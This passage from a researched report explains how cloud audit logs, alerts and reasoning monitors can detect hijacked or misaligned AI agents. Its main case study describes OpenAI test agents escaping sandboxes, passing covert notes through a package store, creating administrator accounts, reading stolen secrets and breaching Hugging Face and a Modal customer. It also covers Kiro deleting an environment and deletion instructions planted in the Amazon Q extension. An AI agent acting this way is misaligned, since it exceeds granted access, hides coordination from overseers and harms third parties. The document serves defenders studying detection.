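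In Maria's case, the company might give the agent permission to read only last year's invoices. If planted text then makes the agent request the customer exports, the storage service refuses, and if data events are turned on, an access-denied error appears in the log beside the agent's name. The same request would have succeeded under the storage agent's usual broad role. According to Zitadel, investigators usually want to see refused requests first.

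Limits written down beforehand are the best argument for investing in identity, because they change what the log contains. The provider can't tell whether a request serves Maria's purpose, but it can tell whether the request is within such a limit, without having to trust the agent. A limit such as "last year's invoices" is easy to write. An open-ended job, such as finding out why a bucket has grown, has no obvious limit, and a tight one would cause honest agents to be refused too. Some services can't express the limit they would need. Zitadel gives the example of Google Drive, whose OAuth permissions have no setting for "these three folders", so a company would have to share the folders with a separate account for the agent or put its own checking service in between.

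When an agent does harm within its permissions, such as deleting the wrong backup, the system doesn't refuse the request. Many companies also seem far from granting narrow permissions. In Baron's survey, 74% of respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than their tasks require.

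## What gave away intruders who used stolen cloud credentials?

Investigators have published several cases of intruders using stolen cloud credentials, some with timestamps precise to the second. These cases help in detecting whether the storage agent has been subverted only where the signs that exposed an intruder would also expose a subverted agent working from its usual machine.

### Detection by place

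AWS issues temporary credentials to a rented machine for that machine's use, so a defender can look for requests that use them from anywhere else. The obvious method is to list every address that belongs to the company and flag requests from other addresses, but large companies start and stop machines all day, and keeping the list current can delay detection by more than 30 minutes.

In 2018, Bengtson, in *Detecting Credential Compromise in AWS*, described a method that needs no list. Bengtson was then a security engineer at Netflix, the video-streaming company. The method works through the audit log one record at a time:

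1. AWS issues credentials to a machine, and CloudTrail records the machine's ID. The defender's software adds the machine to a table and leaves its address blank.
2. When the first request made with those credentials appears in the log, the software fills in the address it came from.
3. The software compares every later request made with those credentials against that address. A different address raises an alarm.
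4. Each time AWS renews the credentials, the software keeps the entry for another six hours. Entries for machines that have shut down lapse.

AWS renewed machine credentials every one to six hours, so a defender who started with an empty table of addresses would cover every running machine within six hours. If a thief used the credentials before the machine did, the software would store the thief's address, and the machine's first request would trigger the alert.

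Legitimate address changes also cause false alarms. A machine may gain a second address, or its requests may start using a private connection, so CloudTrail records a private address instead of the public one. AWS services also make some requests on a machine's behalf. Bengtson handled these cases with exceptions, for example by checking whether the log showed somebody attaching a new address to the machine.

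The method's main limit is that it does not detect requests sent from the machine itself, and no exception can fix this. Bengtson suggested also checking the software name, which can expose an intruder who relays requests through a flawed web application, but not a hijacked agent.

Many AWS customers now get a version of this check from Amazon GuardDuty, a service that analyses logs for signs of attack. According to AWS's *GuardDuty IAM finding types*, GuardDuty raises a high-severity alert when somebody uses a machine's temporary credentials from outside AWS. AWS (2022) added an alert for credentials used from a different AWS account, because a thief could otherwise avoid detection by working from inside AWS. Similar alerts cover credentials issued to containers and serverless functions, which are short programs that AWS runs on demand.

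GuardDuty checks whether a request came from outside AWS or from another account, not whether it came from the original machine. If somebody copied the storage agent's credentials to another machine in the same account, neither alert would apply as AWS describes them. Bengtson's method would catch this, provided the two machines had different addresses.

A company can also trigger these alerts itself, such as by routing its cloud traffic through an office network. AWS recommends suppressing alerts for such known routes. GuardDuty stops alerting on an outside source once continued activity leads its model to treat that source as normal. This reduces noise, but the security team may not get a second alert, so it should resolve the first.

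All these alerts depend on the credentials belonging to a particular machine. They don't work for keys that a company creates for a user, because there is no machine to compare against. Such keys work until somebody disables them, and the intruder in the next case had keys of this kind.

### Administrator rights in eight minutes

On 28 November 2025, an intruder took over an AWS account using access keys that its owner had left in public storage buckets. Brucato and Clark (2026), two researchers at the security company Sysdig, describe the intrusion in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*. The keys belonged to a user that the owner had probably created so that software could automate AI tasks. This user could read settings across most of the account and change the code of serverless functions.

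The intruder first surveyed the account. Six minutes after taking the keys, they tried and failed to assume two roles with administrators' names, then succeeded with three others. By the eighth minute they had changed the code of an existing function that ran with administrator rights and used it to create new keys for an administrator. Three minutes later they created an administrator account of their own. They then copied stored passwords, logs and internal files, called AI models at the victim's expense, and briefly rented a machine that cost almost $33 an hour. They lost access after an hour and 51 minutes.

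CloudTrail recorded much of this, including the refused requests and the new administrator. The intruder used 19 identities (five users and 14 role sessions) and changed IP address with every request, so a search for one user or address would have found only a fragment of the activity. The intruder also named some sessions "explore", "pwned" and "escalation", though a more careful one would have chosen less obvious names. Model invocation logging was off, so the prompts weren't recorded.

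Some of the evidence pointed to a language model. The intruder requested roles in accounts that did not belong to the victim, including two whose account numbers had digits that counted up or down, and one script referred to a code repository that doesn't exist. Brucato and Clark attribute these mistakes to AI hallucination, and they also see the speed at which the long, well-commented code was produced as a sign of AI. This is good evidence that the intruder used AI, but it doesn't show that the activity was hostile, because a company's own agent can also invent an account number, and AWS would refuse that request in the same way.

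Brucato and Clark don't say what first raised an alarm or who ended the intruder's access. They list events that Sysdig has rules to detect, and the three most relevant happened within the first 11 minutes: the change to the function's code, the new keys for an existing user, and the grant of administrator rights. Deployment pipelines routinely change function code, but very little automation needs to create an administrator.

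### Twelve secret reads in 22 seconds

In a second Sysdig case, the intruder moved faster after reaching AWS. On 10 May 2026, the intruder used a known flaw to break into a machine running Marimo, a notebook program for writing and running code. Clark (2026) reports in *AI agent at the wheel* that the intruder found two cloud credentials there. The first request to AWS came about an hour later.

CloudTrail then recorded the intruder checking which identity the credentials belonged to, listing the account's stored secrets and, 21 seconds after the first request, starting to read one of them. Twelve read requests arrived within 22 seconds from 11 different addresses. The secret was a login key for a gateway machine. The intruder used it there four minutes after the first AWS request and had copied an internal database less than two minutes later. Clark says the whole attack took under an hour,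 but his timestamps span almost 69 minutes, including the long pause before the intruder turned to AWS.

Clark argues that the spread of addresses defeats detection by source, which is truer of a rule that counts requests from each address than of one that checks where each credential is used. Almost every request came from a new address, so counting by address would not connect them. But if a company knows that only one program on one machine uses a key, the first request from elsewhere is suspicious, and requests from ten more addresses are even more so.

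The evidence that an AI agent carried out the later part of the attack is stronger than in the first case. Sysdig recorded the commands run on the gateway machine. The intruder guessed at the contents of a database that nothing on the machine described, formatted output for a program to read, and reused values from earlier results. One block of commands began with a note in Chinese meaning "See what else we can do." Clark concludes that a model was choosing each step as it went.

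The storage agent works in the same way when it investigates an unusually large bucket. A defender who recognised these habits could tell an agent from a script, which is useful on a machine where no agent should be running. The habits are less useful on a machine that hosts the company's own agent, because they appear there every day. The evidence for them also came from a record of commands, and CloudTrail would have recorded only the requests to AWS.

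Clark does not say what first raised an alarm in this case either. GuardDuty has a medium-severity alert for unusual reads of stored secrets, so the 12 requests might have triggered it.

### Longer campaigns

An intrusion can include very fast requests and still last for days. *56 AWS API calls in 141 milliseconds*, a report from the log search and monitoring company Elastic, describes an intruder who used CyberStrikeAI, an AI attack tool, against AWS accounts. The CloudTrail record covers eight identities in four accounts over 16 days. In the burst that gives the report its title, requests arrived an average of about 2.5 milliseconds apart. That is too fast for a person entering each request by hand, but an ordinary script could do it, since it can send many requests at once. Elastic built two detections from the case.

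CyberStrikeAI is one of several such tools that researchers at the cloud security company Wiz have seen in real attacks. In *Agentic Attacks*, McCarthy and Ramati (2026) followed one campaign from late October to mid-November 2026 and linked it, with varying confidence, to activity at more than a dozen organisations. Requests against a single target came from more than 220 addresses. The operator tried stolen cloud keys, public sign-up pages and open storage at the same time.

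The attackers' tools did little to disguise their activity. They put words such as "pentest" and "recon" in the software name and in the names of resources they created, and they numbered their tasks in sequence. Wiz says several of its existing rules caught the activity without needing to recognise the AI tool behind it, but this activity was easy to detect. The labels were there only because of how the operators happened to configure their tools. Wiz could use the numbering to connect attacks on different victims, but defenders can't rely on the next operator leaving it in.

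One part of the campaign is closer to the problem of a subverted agent. The operator used stolen credentials for a company's code repositories to run their own instructions in its deployment pipeline. The pipeline had permission to obtain cloud credentials, which gave the operator access to the cloud environment. In such a case, an outsider is responsible for the requests, but the source address may be ordinary because they come from a system the company trusts, under the identity of legitimate automation.

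Stolen credentials can also belong to an AI product without any AI misbehaving. In August 2025, intruders used tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat product sold by the software company Salesloft, to query customer records for about ten days. Many businesses had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept those records. The requests came under the name of an integration that the customers had approved. Cloudflare, an internet services company and one of the victims, reported that it learned of the theft from Salesforce and Salesloft on 23 August.

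The identity company Okta reported that somebody tried to use a stolen token to access its Salesforce account and failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved IP addresses. This restriction works for an integration that runs on a supplier's known servers, but it would not have stopped somebody who had hijacked the chat product itself.

### Can an alarm arrive in time?

A signal in the log is useful during an attack only if somebody sees it before the damage is done. CloudTrail delivers a record about five minutes after the request on average, according to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files*, but AWS does not guarantee that time.

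Cox (2023), in *How fast is CloudTrail today?*, measured how long CloudTrail records took to arrive in the accounts of Tracebit, a company that sells decoys (fake credentials and resources that raise an alarm when anyone uses them). The average was about two and a half minutes, and 99% of records arrived within just over five minutes. Fewer than one in 3,000 took longer than ten minutes, but the slowest took over 16 hours. These figures come from only one company, and its accounts with little activity had longer average delays than its busy ones.

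Software then has to analyse the records. Some rules run at fixed intervals, which adds a few minutes. AWS promises to notify customers of a new type of GuardDuty finding within five minutes, but that seems to cover only the time after GuardDuty has detected the problem. Tracebit's *A hard look at GuardDuty shortcomings* reports a test in which eight of 11 simulated attacks produced the expected alert, with a median delay of 15 minutes. The tester could not tell whether GuardDuty or the test was at fault for the other three. The 15 minutes is a rough guide, because eight alerts are a small sample and Tracebit sells a competing approach.

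Repeat alerts can be much slower. GuardDuty reports repeat occurrences of a finding every six hours by default, though AWS's *Processing GuardDuty findings with Amazon EventBridge* explains that administrators can shorten this to one hour or 15 minutes.

The table applies these delays to the account that the intruder took over in eight minutes. It assumes that the refused role requests trigger the alert, that their records take five minutes to arrive, that a rule runs every five minutes, and that a staff member needs ten minutes to read the alert and act. The intruder's times are from Brucato and Clark, and the defender's are hypothetical.

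| Minute | Intruder | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Takes the user's keys | |
| 6 | Has two role requests refused and three accepted | CloudTrail records the requests |
| 8 | Obtains administrator rights | |
| 11 | Creates a new administrator | The records from minute 6 arrive |
| 16 | | The rule has run and raised an alarm |
| 26 | | Staff start disabling credentials |
| 58 | Begins calling AI models | |
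| 102 | Tries to rent expensive machines | |
| 111 | Loses access | |

The alarm comes eight minutes after the intruder gained administrator rights, but long before the model calls and the rented machine. By minute 26, disabling the stolen keys would not be enough, because the intruder also held three roles, another user's keys and a new administrator account. Staff would have to find and disable all of these too.

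Two refused requests are weak grounds for an alarm, and a company that investigated every refusal would spend much of its time on harmless mistakes. The new administrator at minute 11 is much better evidence. Waiting for it would move the alarm to minute 21 and the response to minute 31, but the delay would have been worthwhile here because the response would still come 27 minutes before the first model call.

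In the Marimo case, the log records would have arrived too late for a person to stop the intruder, who took five minutes and 52 seconds from the first AWS request to the last recorded database query. With an average delay of five minutes, the first record would have arrived less than a minute before the end. Even with Cox's average of two and a half minutes, the company would have had only about 90 seconds before the intruder logged in to the gateway machine. Only an automatic response could act that quickly, and one triggered by a burst of requests would also shut down legitimate agents that work fast.

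Defenders could have even less time to respond to a subverted agent. In both Sysdig cases, much of the intruders' early activity was searching for what their credentials allowed. The storage agent already has its permissions and the location of the backups. If it deletes one, the first suspicious record may be of the deletion itself, when the damage is already done.

### Which signals depend on an outsider?

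An outsider using stolen credentials usually works from a new location, with their own software, and without knowing what the stolen identity is allowed to do. None of this is true of the company's own agent, so the table sorts the main signals by how much they depend on the intruder being an outsider. The examples of ordinary automation are typical causes of these signals, and their frequency will vary between companies.

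| Signal | Does it depend on an outsider? | Could the company's own agent produce it? | Ordinary automation that produces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New place | Yes | Rarely, unless it moves its credentials or its work elsewhere | Machines that gain a new address; rerouted traffic |
| Unfamiliar software | Mostly | Yes, if it writes or installs a new tool | Software updates; new deployment tools |
| Burst of requests | No | Yes | Inventory, monitoring and security-scanning tools, often daily |
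| Refused requests | Partly, because outsiders have to guess | Yes | A scheduled script that has lost a permission, on every run |
| First-ever action | No | Yes, in ordinary work | The first run of a new or updated program |

Credential use from a new location could expose a subverted agent in one situation, if the agent sent its own credentials to another machine. Their use there would look like any other credential theft, and GuardDuty could flag it whatever the agent's motive.

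Unfamiliar software is a less reliable sign that an agent has been hijacked. GuardDuty alerts on requests from three versions of Linux that security testers and attackers use, and a storage agent has no obvious reason to run any of them. But an agent that can write code may write a script to compare ten thousand files, and the script's requests may carry a different software name from the agent's usual one. A hijacked agent that wrote a script to collect customer lists could produce the same change.

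A burst of survey requests is poor evidence that an automated identity has been hijacked. Elastic's detection rule *AWS Discovery API Calls via CLI from a Single Resource* flags an identity that makes many kinds of survey request in a short time through AWS's command-line tool. Elastic rates the rule low severity and lists inventory and compliance scripts, monitoring systems, deployment tools and security scanners among the legitimate causes. It advises investigators to check whether the identity belongs to known automation. That check helps when a thief is using a person's credentials, but the storage agent would always pass it, hijacked or not, because it is known automation.

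Refused requests revealed part of the first Sysdig intrusion because the intruder was guessing. Agents that haven't been subverted guess too, so the targets of refused requests are better evidence than the number of refusals. If an agent's task is to clean up storage, one failed attempt to open an old invoice could be a mistake, but a series of attempts to assume administrators' roles is hard to explain as part of that task.

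First-ever actions have the same weakness as evidence of an intrusion when the identity belongs to an agent. Brucato and Clark recommend treating a call to an AI model as a warning sign if nobody in the account uses that model, and since that intrusion AWS has introduced an optional GuardDuty feature that looks for unusual model calls. Both make sense for an account with predictable activity, but an agent's activity is less predictable. How well a statistical baseline can handle that variation is a separate problem.

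Clark's own recommendation carries over better. He argues that defenders should look for an AI intruder's goals, such as reading credentials, copying a database or gaining administrator rights, because the intruder composes a new sequence of steps for each target. Such a rule does not depend on who is acting or from where. If the storage agent created an administrator, the alarm should sound whether an outsider had stolen its keys, someone had hijacked it with planted text, or it had acted on its own to get more access. The alarm should also sound if an agent turned off logging. GuardDuty has an alert for this, but AWS rates it low severity by default, and a company that runs agents would do well to rank it higher.

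These rules work only for actions outside the agent's job. The storage agent is supposed to read exports and delete old files, so an alarm on every read or deletion would go off constantly during normal work.

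## What did the logs show when organisations' own agents went wrong?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and took over parts of OpenAI's own research systems. No outsider was involved, so staff had to recognise the problem from what the agents did. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, dates many of the events to the minute, in UTC, and describes the alarms staff received and the decisions they made. It is an unusually detailed account of an operator trying to detect its own misaligned agents, but OpenAI was writing about its own failures, and the report rarely identifies which log an alarm came from.

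### A shared credential and a message board

OpenAI trains and tests models in sandboxes, which are virtual computers where an agent can run programs without reaching other systems. Because agents sometimes need to install software there, OpenAI let them fetch packages from Artifactory, a package store that it hosted inside its research network. Many sandboxes used the same credential for the store by design.

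On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found the notes and added their own, so agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart were exchanging messages through the store. Because the shared credential already let them write files, they didn't have to break in. A log of these requests would have shown a known identity using a permission it had, but not which agent wrote which note.

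By 26 May, agents had found a flaw in the store that let them reach the internet through it. Around that time, an internal team noticed some cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. OpenAI doesn't say how the team interpreted this or whom it told. In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know the message board existed.

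### The port sweep of 27 June

On the evening of 26 June, agents taking a test called ExploitGym used a different flaw to become administrators of the package store. ExploitGym measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and OpenAI ran it with some of its usual safeguards turned off. At 20:28 and 20:37, the agents created two administrator accounts of their own.

The next day, a security monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many machines to see which will accept a connection. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation and linked it to agents using the store as "an improvised message board and a network pivot", meaning a way to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

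OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. The most likely reason is that agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe machines, so tracing the sweep to the test seemed to explain it. But the test gave each agent a particular program to attack, and the package store wasn't a target. The responders had enough information to ask why the agents were using it to reach other systems.

The evaluation continued, and from 29 June agents were running their own code on the store. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists the May sighting and this alert among the signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI's technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says "should have".

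### An outage leads responders to the compromise

The agents then used the store so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 5 July. While restoring the store, responders noticed unusual activity and opened a security incident at 19:50. They found an unauthorised user, unauthorised package collections, add-ons that could run commands, and changed settings. Together these showed that somebody had gained administrator control.

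The discovery came almost nine days after the agents created their first administrator account. It was also partly luck, because agents that used the store less might not have caused an outage.

OpenAI took the store offline, saved a copy of its contents and revoked the agents' credentials. By 01:16 on 6 July it had a rebuilt store running. Rebuilding the store erased the message board as a side effect. OpenAI also removed the shared credential from new research workloads, blocked the routes the agents had exploited and limited the kinds of request they could make. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

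This fixed the flawed product quickly but did much less about the agents, which had spent weeks looking for ways around their limits and were about to start the same kind of test again. Jake Williams, a security expert quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), says the security team knew agents were exploiting the store and still didn't add monitoring to catch further attempts. Williams calls this "nothing short of negligence".

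The measures OpenAI lists for 5 and 6 July are all repairs or restrictions, with no new alarms, which supports the factual part of this criticism. Whether this was negligent depends partly on what the responders knew. The people in charge in July apparently lacked information that those who had seen the message board in May and June had.

At 12:56 on 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store failed. OpenAI doesn't say who made them or whether anyone noticed. At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached the internet through the store again. If the failed attempts also came from agents, an alarm on them would have given OpenAI about 35 hours' notice. Refused requests are usually weak evidence, but these were attempts to do exactly what responders had just tried to prevent.

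Removing the shared credential didn't make the agents easier to identify either. On 8 July, an agent set up a new message board using requests that needed no credentials, so a log of those requests could not have shown even a shared account.

About 1,200 agents had used the new board by 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk. They spent six days at OpenAI and focused on the period from 7 to 13 July. Their inquiry did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, so it neither confirms nor contradicts most of the detection history described here.

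The agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on 11 July, and by 13 July they had run code on 41 of those servers. OpenAI reports no alarm of its own during those three days. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company did not know about the breach until a week after it happened.

### Five and a half hours on 19 July

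At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related calls by the package store's roles. This was the closest any alarm in the case came to detecting a subverted agent from cloud logs. A package store performs a narrow range of tasks, so unusual requests by its roles stand out more than an agent's would. The table shows what happened next.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the alert |
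|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises the alert | |
| 14:43 | Agents are reading 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys | 2 h 40 min |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a machine that runs the store | 3 h 56 min |
| 16:48 | An agent creates another administrator account | 4 h 45 min |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping ExploitGym runs | 5 h 34 min |
| 00:55, 20 July | Responders delete the administrator account | 12 h 52 min |

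Unlike in the Marimo case, people had enough time to prevent most of this. OpenAI had two hours and 40 minutes before the entry for the secrets, and another two hours and 54 minutes passed before anyone began stopping the runs. The technical report says OpenAI stopped the evaluations "shortly after investigating the initial alert", but it doesn't say when the investigation began or how long it took. The delay could have come from a late start, a slow investigation or a hard decision.

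The timing of the alerts may have contributed, though OpenAI doesn't mention it as a cause. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on a weekend, and 12:03 UTC on 19 July was just after 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion into its own systems, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that serious alerts now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

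The stolen secrets included credentials for sensors that feed OpenAI's monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that agents used them to interfere with the tool. But an intruder might be able to send the tool false data or silence it, depending on what the credentials allow, so a company in this position has to check its monitoring before relying on it.

In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, shut down six groups of containers and disabled 311 package collections that agents had used for messages.

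### How matching credentials revealed the connection

On 19 July, nobody at OpenAI had connected the alert with Hugging Face. Hugging Face had announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems, without knowing whose it was. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

The agents had been storing files and stolen credentials in somebody else's account on an outside storage service. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found credentials for Hugging Face in files they had preserved from that account. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to its own intrusion. Its investigators had also come across the network name of OpenAI's package store and the same storage account.

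These matches are strong evidence. A credential is a long random string, so two companies investigating separately are very unlikely to find the same one unless their cases are connected. Here the network name and the storage account matched as well. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, describes this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised its agents were responsible.

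Neither company could easily have connected the intrusion at Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents from its own logs. Hugging Face could see somebody using its credentials, but the requests came through outside services that the agents had taken over or borrowed. OpenAI could see unusual activity by its own roles, but its log didn't cover what happened on Hugging Face's servers. When OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July, it said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is accurate for the activity inside OpenAI's own systems, but linking it to the intrusion at Hugging Face depended on the two companies sharing information.

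### Missing records, silent records and dismissed alarms

A company can fail to detect that its own agent has gone wrong because nothing recorded what the agent did, because a record existed but triggered no alarm, or because staff dismissed an alarm as expected work. More logging helps only when the record is missing. If a record existed but triggered no alarm, the company needs a rule that flags it. If staff dismissed the alarm, they need a better way of deciding when an explanation is good enough. The next table shows which of these failures the evidence best supports at each date.

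| Date | Evidence | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | OpenAI later dated the first note and the first internet access to the minute; a team saw some of the activity | A record without an alarm |
| 26 June | Agents created two administrators, and OpenAI reports no alert about them | A record without an alarm |
| 27 June | Staff traced the port sweep to an evaluation and let it continue | An alarm explained as expected work |
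| 5 July | Staff confirmed the compromise and rebuilt the store | None of the three; staff acted on the alarm but only partly understood the cause |
| 8 to 13 July | OpenAI kept transcripts of the agents' work, but its reasoning monitors weren't running on them | A record without an alarm |
| 19 July | Staff investigated the alert and stopped the runs | None of the three; the response was slow |

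No alarm flagged the activity listed for May, but the team noticed it. Their observation could have served as an alarm if it had reached the people who handle incidents. OpenAI hasn't explained why it didn't, so it's unclear whether the team thought the activity was harmless or reported it to somebody who took no action.

There is little evidence that records were missing altogether. Wijk and colleagues say their data lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity, either because nobody recorded it or because it was absent from the files they received. Records are more likely to be missing if a company has only its cloud provider's audit log. OpenAI ran the package store itself, so the provider's log would not normally contain the notes between agents or the creation of administrators inside the store.

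A simple rule that raised an alarm whenever the package store's records showed a new administrator might have been enough. This would have followed Clark's advice to set alarms on an intruder's goals, and agents in an ExploitGym test had no good reason to create administrators there. The alarm would have sounded on the evening of 26 June, before the port sweep, and staff would have found the event much harder to explain as part of the test. This is easier to see in hindsight, and the rule would have needed the store's records to reach the security team's monitoring system.

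Later discoveries also suggest that OpenAI had kept evidence of many incidents that raised no alarm at the time. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that a review of past training and testing led the company to notify dozens of outside parties. Some cases involved exposed credentials or bypassed access controls, and in others agents had posted unwanted material on websites. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed after the Hugging Face attack that their models had hacked real systems during tests.

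The response to the 27 June alert is the hardest of these failures to fix. OpenAI had a record, a rule that flagged it, and staff who correctly identified the source, but they treated the source as a sufficient explanation. A company could make the same mistake with alerts about its own storage agent. Before closing such an alert, staff would also need to check whether the agent's task required that action on that system.

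### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's main change was to extend its reasoning monitors, automated systems that read a model's chain of thought (the text in which it works through a problem before acting) together with the tools it uses. Before the incident, OpenAI ran them on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on the evaluations in this case. By late August, it required them for all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. GPT-5.6 Sol was the less active of the two models in the attack. On 18 November, the company said it now monitors all internal uses involving tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

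The monitoring covers the model's internal activity as well as text. SecurityWeek describes a first stage that inspects this activity at every token and passes anomalies to further automated checks. Normally, only someone who can run a model directly, such as its developer, can inspect its internal activity. The extra monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

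OpenAI also made changes that any company running agents could copy:

- It is setting one minimum standard of monitoring for all its research environments, covering identity requests, network traffic and changes to cloud resources.
- It is adding sensors on individual machines, along with decoys.
- It is testing regularly whether its alarms work.

Under the common standard, a request for new permissions in the cloud logs should get the same scrutiny whether it comes from a test environment or anywhere else.

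Under new rules, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects concerning activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. If OpenAI had applied both limits to the alert of 19 July, staff would have paused the runs by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the entry for the stolen secrets. This assumes that OpenAI would have rated the alert as severe, and that stopping the evaluations would have stopped everything the agents had started.

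The rule would have been less certain to help on 27 June. The alert correctly reported a port sweep, but staff who saw the sweep as part of the test might still have called it a false positive and let the run continue. To prevent this, the rule would have to require staff to check whether OpenAI had authorised the activity, and on which systems. OpenAI says it is writing definitions of this kind, which will specify the behaviours staff must escalate, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents.

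Staff also need to be able to stop the right work quickly. In August, OpenAI was developing tools to find and halt evaluations by type of task or agent. Its website's *Safety* section lists one called Control Room, for tracking and stopping AI workloads, in an entry dated 9 November. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the November announcement, OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The 35 seconds don't include any delay before the order is given, and on 19 July more than five hours passed before responders began stopping the runs.

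### Would the new monitor have caught it?

OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If the breach began at 04:38 on 11 July, the page would have come before 04:38 on 10 July, leaving ample time to stop the evaluations.

The estimate is plausible because the agents often described what they were doing. While considering an attack on Hugging Face, one wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized." Such text gives a monitor much better evidence than a log of identity requests does, at least while models continue to state their plans openly.

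But OpenAI made this judgement in hindsight. It used findings from the investigation, which it wouldn't have had in July, to make the monitor better at finding the kinds of behavior in this incident, and then judged how the monitor would have performed on the same incident. A fairer test would use a different kind of misbehavior that the developers hadn't studied. OpenAI also gives no false-positive rate. If the monitor had paged staff about dozens of harmless evaluations in the same week, they might have treated this alert as they treated the port sweep.

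The estimate also covers only Hugging Face. Agents had regained internet access on 8 July, and on 9 July they ran code in a customer's application hosted with Modal, a cloud computing company. A page "more than a day" before the Hugging Face breach could have come before or after that intrusion. The review by Wijk and colleagues doesn't establish which, because it didn't cover safeguards.

Despite these doubts, the estimate supports running such monitors on internal tests. OpenAI already had the technology in July but wasn't using it on evaluations where it had deliberately turned off other safeguards. Not using it there would have been a mistake even if the new monitor had caught the agents a day later than OpenAI thinks.

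### A deletion by Kiro and planted instructions in Amazon Q

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had caused a 13-hour disruption to an AWS service in December 2025. According to the newspaper's sources, engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes, and it decided to delete and rebuild an environment.

Amazon disputed this explanation. It blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. The company argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It also said the disruption was limited to one region and one service, which customers use to review their cloud spending.

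Both explanations can be true. The access settings made the deletion possible, and the agent may still have chosen a method that its user didn't want. An audit log would normally record the deletion as a management event, with the role and the time, and investigators could compare the role's permissions with those the engineer was supposed to have. If Kiro was working under the engineer's role, the log might not show whether the person or the agent chose to delete the environment. Investigators would then need the record of the engineer's session with Kiro, including anything the engineer had approved.

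In the other incident, in July 2025, an outsider altered the public source code of the Amazon Q extension, which puts Amazon's AI assistant inside a popular code editor. The outsider added instructions for the assistant to delete files and cloud resources, and Amazon then distributed the altered version to users. AWS said in a security bulletin that the added code failed to run because of a syntax error and that the incident did not affect customers' resources. It withdrew the version and released a clean one.

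Because the attack failed, no customer's log contains its results. If it had worked, each affected customer would have seen deletions made with a developer's own credentials, probably from the developer's usual computer. The deletions could have looked like a developer's mistake, or like an agent choosing a drastic method, as Kiro reportedly did. AWS might have noticed similar deletions in many accounts at once, a pattern no single customer could see. Investigators could have found the planted text in the extension's source code without any cloud logs.

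The three cases involve a disputed error, an attempted hijacking and misalignment. For each, the table lists what an audit log could contribute and where an investigator would look for the cause.

| Case | What a cloud audit log could show | Where to look for the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro, December 2025 | An authorised deletion, and the role that made it | The role's permissions and the session between engineer and agent |
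| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Deletions under developers' credentials, if the attack had worked | The extension's source code |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Unusual identity requests and reads of stored secrets | The agents' reasoning and their messages to each other |

In each case, the log could help establish what happened and limit the damage, but the cause would be recorded elsewhere. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident mainly as a security problem, and only after learning more as the result of models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The alert of 19 July was the same under either description, and its immediate use was to show responders which roles to investigate.

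## What do host, container and network records add?

Inside Hugging Face, the OpenAI agents read local files, started programs and moved between machines. These actions are not requests to a cloud provider, so audit logs such as CloudTrail don't record them. Workload telemetry can fill part of that gap, and the July intrusion, seen from Hugging Face's side, is the best public case for judging how much. The case is favourable for detection because the agents were outsiders who took over software with a narrow, predictable job.

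### Four kinds of record

A host is the physical or virtual machine that a program runs on. Monitoring software on the host, called a sensor, can record each program that starts, which program started it, the text of the command, and the files and connections it opens.

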